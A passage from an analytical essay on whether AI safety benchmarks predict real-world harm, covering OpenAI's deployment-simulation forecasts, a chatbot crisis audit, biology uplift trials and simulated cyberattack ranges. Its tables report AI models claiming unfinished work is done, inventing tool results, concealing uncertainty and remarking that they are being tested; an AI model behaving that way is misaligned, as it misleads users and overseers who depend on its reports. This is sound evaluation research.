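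| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 | 47.6 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 | 18.6 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 32.1 | 10.6 | 12.6 | |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 | 23.7 |
| Graphic violence | 13.7 | 11.5 | 11.4 | 12.1 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 0.7 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 5.2 | 3.1 | 3.5 | |
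| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 3.7 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning contradicts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 | |
| Claiming to have finished unfinished work | 259.1 | 281.2 | 256.0 | |
| Concealing uncertainty | 246.8 | 339.0 | 244.0 | |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 | |
| Using the browser as a calculator and presenting it as a search | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | |
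| Claiming real-world experiences | 34.5 | 15.4 | 49.0 | |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 17.6 | 22.6 | 45.0 | |
| Claiming to work in the background | 8.3 | 12.1 | 16.0 | |
| Remarking in its reasoning that it is being tested | 2.2 | 2.7 | 10.3 | |

#### Which predictions held

Williams and colleagues registered predictions that the simulation would outperform both the previous rates and the difficult prompts, and that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of replies.

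They scored the first two by log-loss, where a lower number means a better forecast. Stewart and colleagues used the same measure in the HarmBench audit.

The history of the forecasts affects how much weight the results deserve. Each p-value below is the chance of a result at least as favourable to the simulation as the one observed, if the two methods were equally good.

| Forecasts | Simulation against previous rates | Simulation against difficult prompts |
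|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before anyone on the team saw the outcomes | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections made with the outcomes known | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The only forecasts made before the release supported neither prediction. The team then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts, which clearly beat the difficult-prompts baseline. Later they found two mistakes that had favoured the simulation. One had weakened the baseline, and the other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of contradicted facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Williams and colleagues say the final result against the baseline should not count as confirmatory. OpenAI's public announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calls the GPT-5.4 predictions pre-registered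 and doesn't mention the April revision.

The first comparison depends heavily on one category. The simulation had a lower loss than the previous rates in 11 of 20 categories, but it badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would contradict its own reasoning. Without that category, the simulation would also have the lower average loss. Log-loss gives common behaviours much more weight than rare ones. The simulation's forecast was 3.5 times too low for extremism and off by a factor of 2.5 for contradicted facts, but the error for contradicted facts added about 40 times as much to the loss. Someone who cares more about extremism than about invented facts would want a different scoring rule.

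Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the simulation's predicted rates correlated with actual rates at 0.91 on a log scale, mostly because some behaviours are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about 1.5-fold for both.

Predicting change is harder, and the simulation did this better than the difficult prompts. In 13 cases, the rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and the prompts in 7. Three of the prompts' six misses were for extremism, where no model failed any prompt, so the prompts gave no direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the prompts in 7 of 10. Developers also can't know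 before release which changes will be large, and across all 27 changes the difference was smaller, with 20 correct against 16.

The worst forecast was for using the browser as a calculator, which was 21 times as common as predicted. Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulation software and the software that runs ChatGPT. When they compared simulations that differed only in whether the conversations came from before or after the release, the largest gap was about 2.5-fold. They have since changed the software, so later forecasts may be better, but the published results don't test this.

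The third prediction was consistent with the evidence. A behaviour that occurs in 0.003% of replies should appear about 20 times in 700,000 replies, with only about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The conclusion also assumes that the automated search never misses a new behaviour that occurs at least ten times. The main support for that assumption is that the search would have caught the calculator behaviour before GPT-5.1's release, when it was new and fairly common.

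Models rarely recognise the replayed conversations as a test, which gives the method a clear advantage over ordinary tests. Outsiders can also use a version of it. When the team started from WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, which is still accurate enough to be useful for some decisions.

#### Graders on both sides

GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated and the real replies. This makes the two rates comparable, but it also hides any error that affects both. If the grader misses half of all unsafe replies about self-harm, both rates will be half what they should be and the forecast will look just as accurate.

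Small grading errors matter a lot when rates are this low. If the grader wrongly flagged 2 harmless replies in every 100,000, more than half of the self-harm cases in GPT-5.4's rate of 3.7 per 100,000 would be mistakes. Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had already validated for its release documents, but having people grade a sample of flagged and unflagged replies would show whether the rates measured in real use are right.

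How often a model misbehaves is also an imperfect measure of harm, because a user may ignore an unsafe reply or be injured as a result of one that looked harmless. The study shows that a developer can forecast how often a grader will object to a model's replies, usually with small errors but occasionally with very large ones.

### An audit with clinicians

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) ran Slingshot AI's mental-health chatbot, Ash, and six general-purpose models through four published safety tests. They then examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash. Human judges did part of this work. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot.

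Ash gave harmful replies 6.2% of the time on test prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, compared with 18% to 52% for the other models. All the models scored close to 100% on two of the other tests, so those tests could not have tracked any difference in harm between the models.

A language model flagged 800 of the real conversations for possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Ash's own safety classifier had already caught most of them. Clinicians reviewed the rest and confirmed 80 cases, and Ash had failed to offer crisis resources in three of those. Because the first filter was a language model, Stamatis and colleagues also had clinicians review 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the model's results. The clinicians found six cases, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six.

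The study reports, with 95% confidence, that no more than 0.5% of all conversations contain a missed case. The failure rate among conversations that involve a risk is more relevant to a user in crisis. With six successes out of six, the true value of that rate could still be as high as 46%.

This audit is a better check on the replies than one that uses only a model as the judge. It can't show whether benchmark scores track harm, because it covered only one product. The researchers would need similar audits of several chatbots, including some that did badly on the tests. The benchmark also counted harmful content, while the audit counted missing crisis resources.

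### Estimating exposure from a benchmark

Researchers who can't see a model's real conversations can instead use the exposure formula from Yu and colleagues, the unrefused share of prompts times their prevalence in WildChat. Their table for Claude 3 Haiku contains an error in two of its four rows:

| Category | Refusal rate in the table | Prevalence | Printed result | Result from the table's inputs | Corrected result |
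|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 0.000011 | 0.000011 |
| Hate or toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| Violence or extremism | 0.806 | 0.0079 | 0.0115 | 0.0015 | 0.0012 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 0.0593 | 0.0012 | 0.0090 | 0.0115 |

The table's printed inputs give $(1 - 0.806) \times 0.0079 \approx 0.0015$ for violence and extremism and $(1 - 0.848) \times 0.0593 \approx 0.0090$ for sexual content, but neither matches the printed result. A chart in the paper's appendix gives the refusal rate as 0.806 for sexual content and 0.848 for violence and extremism, so the table has swapped both the refusal rates and the results of these two rows. With the correct rates, the model leaves about one sexual request unrefused in every 87 queries, rather than the one in 110 that the table's refusal rate would give. For violence and extremism, it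 is about one in 830. Sexual content is therefore the more common exposure by a factor of about ten, which reverses the table's ordering.

The paper's general point holds, because similar refusal rates still lead to very different exposures. Its individual estimates are less reliable, because the formula uses the refusal rate on benchmark prompts instead of the refusal rate on real requests in each category.

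Benchmark prompts and real requests may differ a lot. AIR-Bench 2024, the benchmark in this example, consists mostly of prompts that a language model wrote and people reviewed. Prompts written to represent a forbidden category tend to be clear examples of it. Real users are often vaguer, or reach the subject after a long conversation. One Ash user referred to self-harm in a private code of shapes and colours, and the product's classifier missed it when the user didn't state the meaning. Real requests can also be milder than the benchmark's. Much of the sexual content in WildChat could be fiction about consenting adults, which some developers allow. If Claude 3 Haiku refused only half of the real sexual requests, the exposure would be 0.030, more than twice the estimate, but a smaller share of it would be harmful.

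OpenAI's figures make a rough test of the formula possible. Multiplying GPT-5.4's failure rates on the difficult prompts by the WildChat prevalences gives a predicted rate per 100,000 replies, which can be set against the rate that OpenAI's graders measured:

| Category | Failures on difficult prompts | Predicted rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 397 | 110 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 8 | 39 |
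| Self-harm | 1.3% | 0.7 | 3.7 |

The predictions put the three categories in the right order, but they are off by a factor of about four to six. They are too high for sexual content and too low for the other two, so no single correction would fix them. This isn't a fair test of Yu and colleagues' own numbers, because OpenAI selected its prompts for difficulty, the categories have different definitions, and WildChat is older than the traffic it stands in for. Still, the comparison suggests treating an exposure estimate as accurate to within an order of magnitude at best, which is roughly how Yu and colleagues present it.

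### How a good proxy can mislead

Even if several models with higher refusal scores turned out to cause less harm, that would not necessarily mean that raising a model's score will make it safer. Medical researchers have learned to distrust this inference.

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for an outcome patients care about, as blood pressure stands in for strokes. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them hoping to prevent deaths.

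The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether drugs that suppress extra heartbeats also reduce deaths. It first gave patients the drugs openly, then randomly assigned those whose extra beats had declined to continue with a drug or take a placebo. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%).

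The extra beats predicted death, and the drugs suppressed them. But the drugs could also trigger fatal heart rhythms, which the count of extra beats didn't reveal.

Ross Prentice, a biostatistician, proposed a condition that would exclude such cases in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). Let $Z$ be the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $T$ the true outcome. Besides requiring that the surrogate predict the outcome, he required that

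$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$$

Patients with the same surrogate value should have the same expected outcome, whichever treatment they received. This was not true of the heart drugs. Among patients whose extra beats had declined, those who kept taking a drug were more likely to die than those who did not.

For a safety benchmark, $S$ is the score, $T$ is harm to users, and $Z$ is whatever the developer did to get the score. If one developer trains a model to recognise users in danger, and another makes its model end any conversation that mentions suicide, both models might score 0.94 on a refusal test. The second model could leave a suicidal teenager without help, and nobody could tell this from the score alone. A correlation between score and harm in past models doesn't rule this out, because a developer can find a new way to raise the score without reducing harm.

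Prentice's condition is hard to establish from one trial because a small remaining effect of the treatment is difficult to rule out. Researchers therefore also look at many trials together. They estimate the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the true outcome in each trial, then check whether the two agree. *Disease-Free Survival Versus Overall Survival As a Primary End Point for Adjuvant Colon Cancer Studies* (Sargent et al., 2005) did this with 20,898 patients from 18 trials. The surrogate was survival without the cancer returning. The effects on it correlated at 0.92 with the effects on overall survival, and the two outcomes led to the same conclusion in 23 of 25 comparisons. This is good evidence for using the surrogate with similar treatments for the same cancer, but the link might not hold for a drug that works in a new way.

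Each new release of a model is a little like a trial, because both the benchmark score and the rate of harm can change. OpenAI's data allow a small version of the analysis, using graded misbehaviour in place of harm. On a log scale, changes in failure rates on the difficult prompts correlate at about 0.6 with changes in real use, leaving out cases where a benchmark failure rate was zero. The prompts therefore gave some information about real use, but they could also be badly wrong. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, failures on the sexual-content prompts fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, while the rate in real use rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000. The simulation also wrongly predicted a fall.

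The 0.6 is uncertain because it comes from three changes of model at one company, and several categories had only about ten cases in each of the earlier samples.

### Crash ratings and real collisions

Researchers have compared scores from a car safety test with recorded deaths. In the test, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US organisation funded by insurers, drives a barrier that represents the front of an SUV into the driver's side of a car. It then rates the car good, acceptable, marginal or poor.

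Teoh and Lund (2011), two of the institute's researchers, checked these ratings in *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*. For left-side impacts from 2000 to 2009, they divided the number of drivers killed, taken from the federal record of fatal crashes, by the number of drivers involved, estimated from a national sample of police reports. They included only cars with standard head and torso side airbags, and adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the car's type and weight.

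Drivers' risk of death was lower with each step up in their car's rating. It was 49% lower in cars rated marginal than in cars rated poor, 64% lower in cars rated acceptable and 70% lower in cars rated good.

People chose their own cars, so careful drivers may have picked the better-rated ones. Dividing deaths by the number of crashes reduces this problem, because it compares only people who were in a crash. Teoh and Lund got similar results when they divided by the number of registered cars instead. Occupants of better-rated cars also died less often in most other types of crash. The researchers attribute this to stronger passenger compartments, though unmeasured differences between cars or drivers could partly explain the difference.

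This study met most of the requirements of a criterion check. Its outcome measure was deaths, taken from public records that the institute had no part in grading. The crashes also involved the same kind of impact as the test.

Chatbots are harder to check in this way. A car on the road is nearly identical to the one tested in the laboratory, but developers keep adjusting a model's instructions after release. Williams and colleagues found that a typical misbehaviour rate varied more while one model was in service than it changed from that model to the next, though seasonal changes in use may explain part of this. Attackers also look for whatever a model's developer failed to test, whereas collisions don't change in response to crash ratings.

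### What safety benchmarks have passed

No AI safety benchmark appears to have passed a check like the one on crash ratings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone doesn't reliably predict real-world behaviour. One study it cites found that models with strong benchmark results gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous replies across more than 300,000 real medical interactions.

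Some benchmarks have passed easier checks. For example, results from AgentHarm and HarmBench agree with those from other tests of harmful compliance. But the results would agree even if all the tests missed the same danger. Wang and colleagues also describe all the external outcomes they use as stand-ins for real-world harm.

OpenAI's difficult prompts have come closest to being tested against real harm, because the company has compared them with behaviour in real use. They predicted the direction of change somewhat better than chance, but gave poor estimates for several categories. They come from real conversations with the same product, an advantage HarmBench lacks, so there is little reason to expect handwritten prompts to do better. Nobody seems to have run that comparison, however.

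Developers still rely on evidence of this type. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls the model "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than GPT-5.6 Sol, citing its replies to difficult requests from real use and from human testers. The claim may well be true, and OpenAI could test it by publishing both models' rates of misbehaviour in real use, with people checking a sample of the grades.

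## Supporting the link for rare and catastrophic harms

Researchers can compare a benchmark with real use, as OpenAI did with its difficult prompts, only when the harm happens often enough to count. When a harm is very rare, the absence of incidents is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Nobody has yet carried out a biological attack with an AI model's help, for example, and Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives this as one reason informed people still disagree about the danger.

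### What a run of safe results rules out

Suppose a model behaves safely in all of $n$ independent trials. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a run is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A model that refused all 400 of HarmBench's text requests could still comply with as many as one in 133 requests of the same kind. To rule out a failure rate above one in a million, testers would need about three million representative trials without failure.

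Even a one-in-a-million failure rate isn't low for a popular product, because it would mean about 1,000 failures in every billion queries. Deployed models process billions of queries a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

The bound also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half, the bound doubles to $6/n$. And rewording 100 requests 30,000 times each doesn't produce three million independent trials, because a model that refuses one version will probably refuse most of the others.

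The same arithmetic applies to the absence of attacks so far. The relevant trials are serious attempts by people using a model, and nobody knows how many there have been. If there had been ten and all had failed, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as $1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 26\%$. (The $3/n$ shortcut is accurate only for larger samples.)

### Extrapolating to rarer behaviour

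A pass-or-fail grade leaves out information that could help estimate rare harms. A model that refuses a request once may have had a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-million chance of complying. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, estimate this "elicitation probability" for each query. They then measure how the highest values grow as the number of queries increases, and extrapolate the trend to larger numbers of queries than they tested.

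Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. The method assumes that, for large $n$,

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

and it fits $C$ and $k$ to the ten highest probabilities in the test. The formula comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, which allows three possible shapes for the tail of a distribution. Jones and colleagues assume one of the three, the Gumbel shape.

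Suppose, for example, that $Q(100)$ is one in a million and $Q(1{,}000)$ is one in 10,000. The logarithm of $Q$ has shrunk in size by a third, so it should shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries. That gives about one in 460 at 10,000 queries and one in 60 at 100,000. A tester who sent each of 1,000 queries once would probably have seen no harmful output.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write queries asking for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or about 50-fold, which suggests that a minority of forecasts were off by several orders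 of magnitude. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the ten with the highest probabilities, had an average error of 2.4 on the same scale and was too low 72% of the time.

This improves on counting failures because it can warn of risk before any failure occurs. But it assumes that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution. Attackers who adapt after each refusal break that assumption, and the study covers only attackers who don't adapt. The tail could also change shape beyond the tested range. Most of the experiments forecast the probability of a particular sentence or keyword, so even a perfect forecast wouldn't show whether anyone could use the reply to hurt people.

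### Breaking the hazard into steps

Researchers who can't observe a catastrophe usually study what a person would have to do to cause one. For a biological attack, this includes planning, obtaining materials, laboratory work and release. The chance of success is a product:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{step 1}) \times P(\text{step 2} \mid \text{step 1}) \times \dots$$

Poor results on capability tests have been useful evidence of safety because a model that can't help with a difficult step leaves that step as hard as before. For example, a model that can't answer questions about laboratory work is unlikely to guide a beginner through it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, writes that until recently companies could help rule out risks by showing that their models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks (METR, 2026).

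A high score is harder to interpret than a low one, because answering questions is only one of many things an attacker needs. Refusal tests like HarmBench have the opposite weakness, since a pass shows little even though a failure is informative. Once models outperform experts on question-answering tests, testers have to use tasks closer to the hazard.

| Stage | Biology | Cyberattacks | What it leaves out |
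|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Troubleshooting questions about laboratory work | Questions to a chatbot | Whether anyone can act on the answers |
| Separate tasks | Analysis and planning on a computer | "Capture the flag": breaking into one system to find a hidden string | Long sequences of steps, physical skill |
| Realistic exercise | Beginners working in a laboratory | An attack on a simulated company network | Obtaining materials, avoiding active defenders |

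Testers can use each stage to check the one before it. If models that do better on the questions also make people more successful in the laboratory, testers can rely on the questions between laboratory trials, which are slow and expensive. If they don't, testers need to interpret the question scores differently.

Some of these checks cover only a small increase in realism. *LABBench2* (2026) revised an earlier set of biology research tasks by asking for free-form answers and making models find or read the relevant files. Models scored 26% to 46% lower than on the corresponding task families in the old version. The revision changed the answer format, context and questions together, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of realism, but it shows that the old scores depended heavily on how the benchmark posed its problems.

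The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that three dozen leading experts, who each took only part of the test, averaged 22%. Beginners with a model's help averaged 28%, and the latest models working alone scored 55% to 61%.

The figure for beginners comes from Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), who compared people using models with people using only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. According to Scale AI, which led the study, the group with models consistently did better and beat trained experts on several benchmarks. But on the virology test, beginners with models scored only about half as high as the latest models did alone. They may have used older models, which would explain part of the gap. The rest would mean that people lose much of a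 model's ability when they have to ask the right questions and recognise wrong answers.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

The most realistic biology test so far took place in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off.

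Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals and safety training but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group they came from. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome in advance as completion of all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus).

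| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The models made no significant difference to the main outcome, though two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead. They seem to have helped somewhat with growing cells, where that group succeeded about six days sooner. The estimate for a typical task comes from a statistical model that Hong and colleagues chose after the trial, when too few people had finished for the planned analysis to have much power. It gives an 85.5% probability that the models helped at all.

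The group with models was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already completed the first four.

Multiplying the effects on separate tasks also doesn't give a reliable estimate for the whole sequence. The trial's statistical model estimated a ratio of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) for completing all three core tasks, whereas multiplying an effect of 1.42 across three tasks would give 2.9. One likely reason is that the most capable participants tended to complete every task and the rest got stuck early, with or without an AI model.

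#### Wrong advice or untrained hands

One interpretation of the trial is that question-based tests overstate the danger. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skill comes from practice and mentorship, and that written instructions can't replace it. Students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to learn to use a pipette properly. This account fits the trial, where participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model. Participants with models also lost confidence in them over the eight weeks, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

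But the results for the cell-growing task fit poorly with Olvera's argument. Hong and colleagues had expected the task to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. More than half of the internet group managed it without a teacher.

Assembling DNA was much harder, and the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, present an analysis of the participants' transcripts by RAND and SecureBio, the organisation that developed the virology test. They conclude that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier, and that models from 2026 give more accurate advice.

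How well the trial applies to current models depends on what held the participants back. If it was wrong advice, better models should help them more, and the 2025 result is already out of date. If it was a lack of hands-on skill, better advice will change much less. The transcripts can't show that beginners would now succeed, though, because the accuracy of advice is measured at an earlier stage.

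The other main interpretation is that the trial was too small to rule out an effect that matters. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of beginners would succeed without models and 27% with them, a gap of 15 percentage points. The trial is evidence against a gap that large, since a rough calculation from its counts puts the true difference between 10 points lower with models and 7 points higher. However, the predicted ratio of $27/12 = 2.25$ is inside the trial's interval for the ratio. The forecasters clearly overestimated how many beginners would succeed, but they may have been right about how much a model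 multiplies the chance of success.

Other features of the trial could make its result too low or too high to apply to real attackers. Participants had four hours of training in using models, and 40% of those with access to models never uploaded an image for advice. GPT-5 became available partway through, and Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before the end. A determined attacker might practise for longer and use better tools. But participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or connect the tasks into one project. The trial also tested only beginners, so it can't show what a model adds to a team of experts.

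So the trial gives good reason to doubt that high scores on virology questions meant a large absolute increase in beginners' success in mid-2025. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, similarly claims "some confidence" that there was no large effect. The trial is much weaker evidence about models released since.

METR's post, by one of the trial's researchers, proposes repeating such trials about twice a year and using the results to validate the benchmarks that developers can run on every model. This would resemble how Sargent and colleagues checked a surrogate endpoint across 18 cancer trials. The AI trial provides only one data point for such a check, and it can't compare individual models because participants could switch between them freely.

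The trial cost $1.9 million, less than METR's figure of $2.9 million for the biology benchmark LAB-Bench. METR considers staff a bigger obstacle than money, because the trial needed four people for over a year. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running.

### Attacks on simulated networks

Researchers can make a cyberattack test more realistic without recruiting anyone, because they can build the target in software. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how testing progressed from questioning chatbots to capture-the-flag challenges, and then to whole simulated networks called cyber ranges. Until April 2025, no model could complete the institute's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the institute tested in spring 2026, succeeded on 73% of its attempts at these tasks.

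Those tasks test one skill at a time. The institute therefore built "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the goal as stealing data from a protected internal database, with nine milestones. To do this, the model has to find weaknesses, steal credentials and move from one machine to another.

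Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. In May 2026, the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version is better, since two models that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by at least three successes in about 26% of comparisons this size. Ten attempts are still enough to show that the attack is possible, because a single success establishes that if the test is realistic. Ruling out a rare ability would take an enormous number of trials without a success.

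The institute says its range is easier to attack than a real network. The range has no active defenders, little of the defensive software that companies often use, and no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers also gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. The institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once it has access, but it can't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

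*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) estimates how much defenders reduce attackers' success. It tested AI attackers on several simulated networks, first undefended and then with another AI agent defending them. Attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time without a defender and 0% to 55% with one. In a simulated military network of 15 machines, a defender running on Claude Opus 4.6 kept the attacker from taking over any machines. In a company network, it reduced the number taken over by 45%.

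These are different networks from the institute's, so nobody can subtract the difference from Mythos Preview's score. Many real organisations also have no defender watching, and for them the undefended range may be the more realistic test.

The range could also understate what a model can do. The institute limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes), and performance was still improving at that limit. Failures can be hard to interpret too. The first version of Mythos Preview never completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office-network part, so the test provided little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder reports that the institute is now building harder tests with active defences.

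### How much evidence is enough

The biology trial and the cyber ranges cannot prove whether a model is too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards, and waiting for proof is also a decision. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

The best-known argument about how much evidence to require comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should demand much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Heather Douglas later turned this into advice that scientists should weigh the social and ethical consequences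 of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly" (quoted in *Inductive Risk*).

A simple calculation shows how this works for safeguards. Let $p$ be the probability that a model gives dangerous help, $L$ the loss if it does and the developer has added no safeguards, and $C$ the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary. If the safeguards work, adding them is the better choice when

$$pL > (1-p)C, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

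If the two mistakes are equally bad, the developer should add safeguards when $p$ exceeds 50%. If missing a real danger is 100 times worse, the threshold falls to about 1%.

The biology trial's interval for a typical task implies roughly a 13% chance that the models more than doubled beginners' success, if the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Suppose that a doubling would be dangerous. Two people who agree completely about the data could still make different decisions. Someone who thinks missing a danger is as bad as requiring unnecessary safeguards would do nothing, while someone who thinks missing a danger is 100 times worse would require safeguards.

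One objection is that scientists should report the 13% and leave the decision to others. Rudner replied that anyone who reports that probability has already accepted the hypothesis that it is 13%. This reply is less convincing than his original argument. A researcher can report a range of estimates and their assumptions without acting on any of the estimates, and some philosophers hold that values should affect what we do but not what we believe.

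But testers must make some of these choices themselves, because they have to define success before they can report a probability. After their trial ended, but before they knew which group any sample came from, Hong and colleagues lowered the amount of virus that counted as success because they had given participants only small amounts of material. A stricter definition would have left even fewer successes and made an effect harder to detect. The best protection is to publish such choices, as they did, so that readers with different views of the stakes can judge the result for themselves.

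### Treating a threshold as reached

Several developers set capability thresholds in advance and promise stronger safeguards for any model that reaches one. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards as a precaution. According to Hindustan Times, they "could no longer rule out" that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons, and scores on tests like the virology questions influenced these decisions.

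An ordinary significance test assumes that the model doesn't help, and the burden of proof is on whoever claims that it does. A precautionary approach reverses that burden, so a developer needs evidence of safety before removing a safeguard. The biology trial found no significant effect, which would be no reason to act under the ordinary standard. But the trial's interval extends to a 2.6-fold increase, so it doesn't provide the evidence of safety that the precautionary approach requires.

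Given the stakes, the precaution was reasonable on the evidence available in 2025, and the trial's result doesn't make it a mistake. METR also argues that safeguards take months to build, so a developer who waits until a trial finds a dangerous effect will have nothing ready. Timing matters less for a model available only through the developer's own service, because the developer can tighten safeguards after release. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't take them back, and so needs stronger evidence beforehand.

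A precautionary classification is a decision made under uncertainty, and people misuse it when they cite it as a finding. It doesn't show that the model can help a beginner make a weapon or validate the benchmark that prompted it. Because virology scores prompted the developers' precautions, citing those precautions as further evidence that the scores predict danger counts the same scores twice.

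Precaution also has drawbacks. Classifiers that block dangerous biology questions also block some from legitimate scientists. And if no feasible study can rule out serious help, every later model will receive the same classification, and the classification will no longer distinguish between models. A developer can reduce this problem by stating in advance which results would lead it to relax or tighten the safeguards. METR suggested 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect, which could be a starting point now that the trial has provided a baseline.

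The precaution also makes the safety case depend on whether the safeguards work, and developers have to show that they do with their own tests. If a classifier blocked all 10,000 test attempts to get dangerous help, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, even if attackers behave exactly like the testers.

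## Building trust through successive correction without an independent standard

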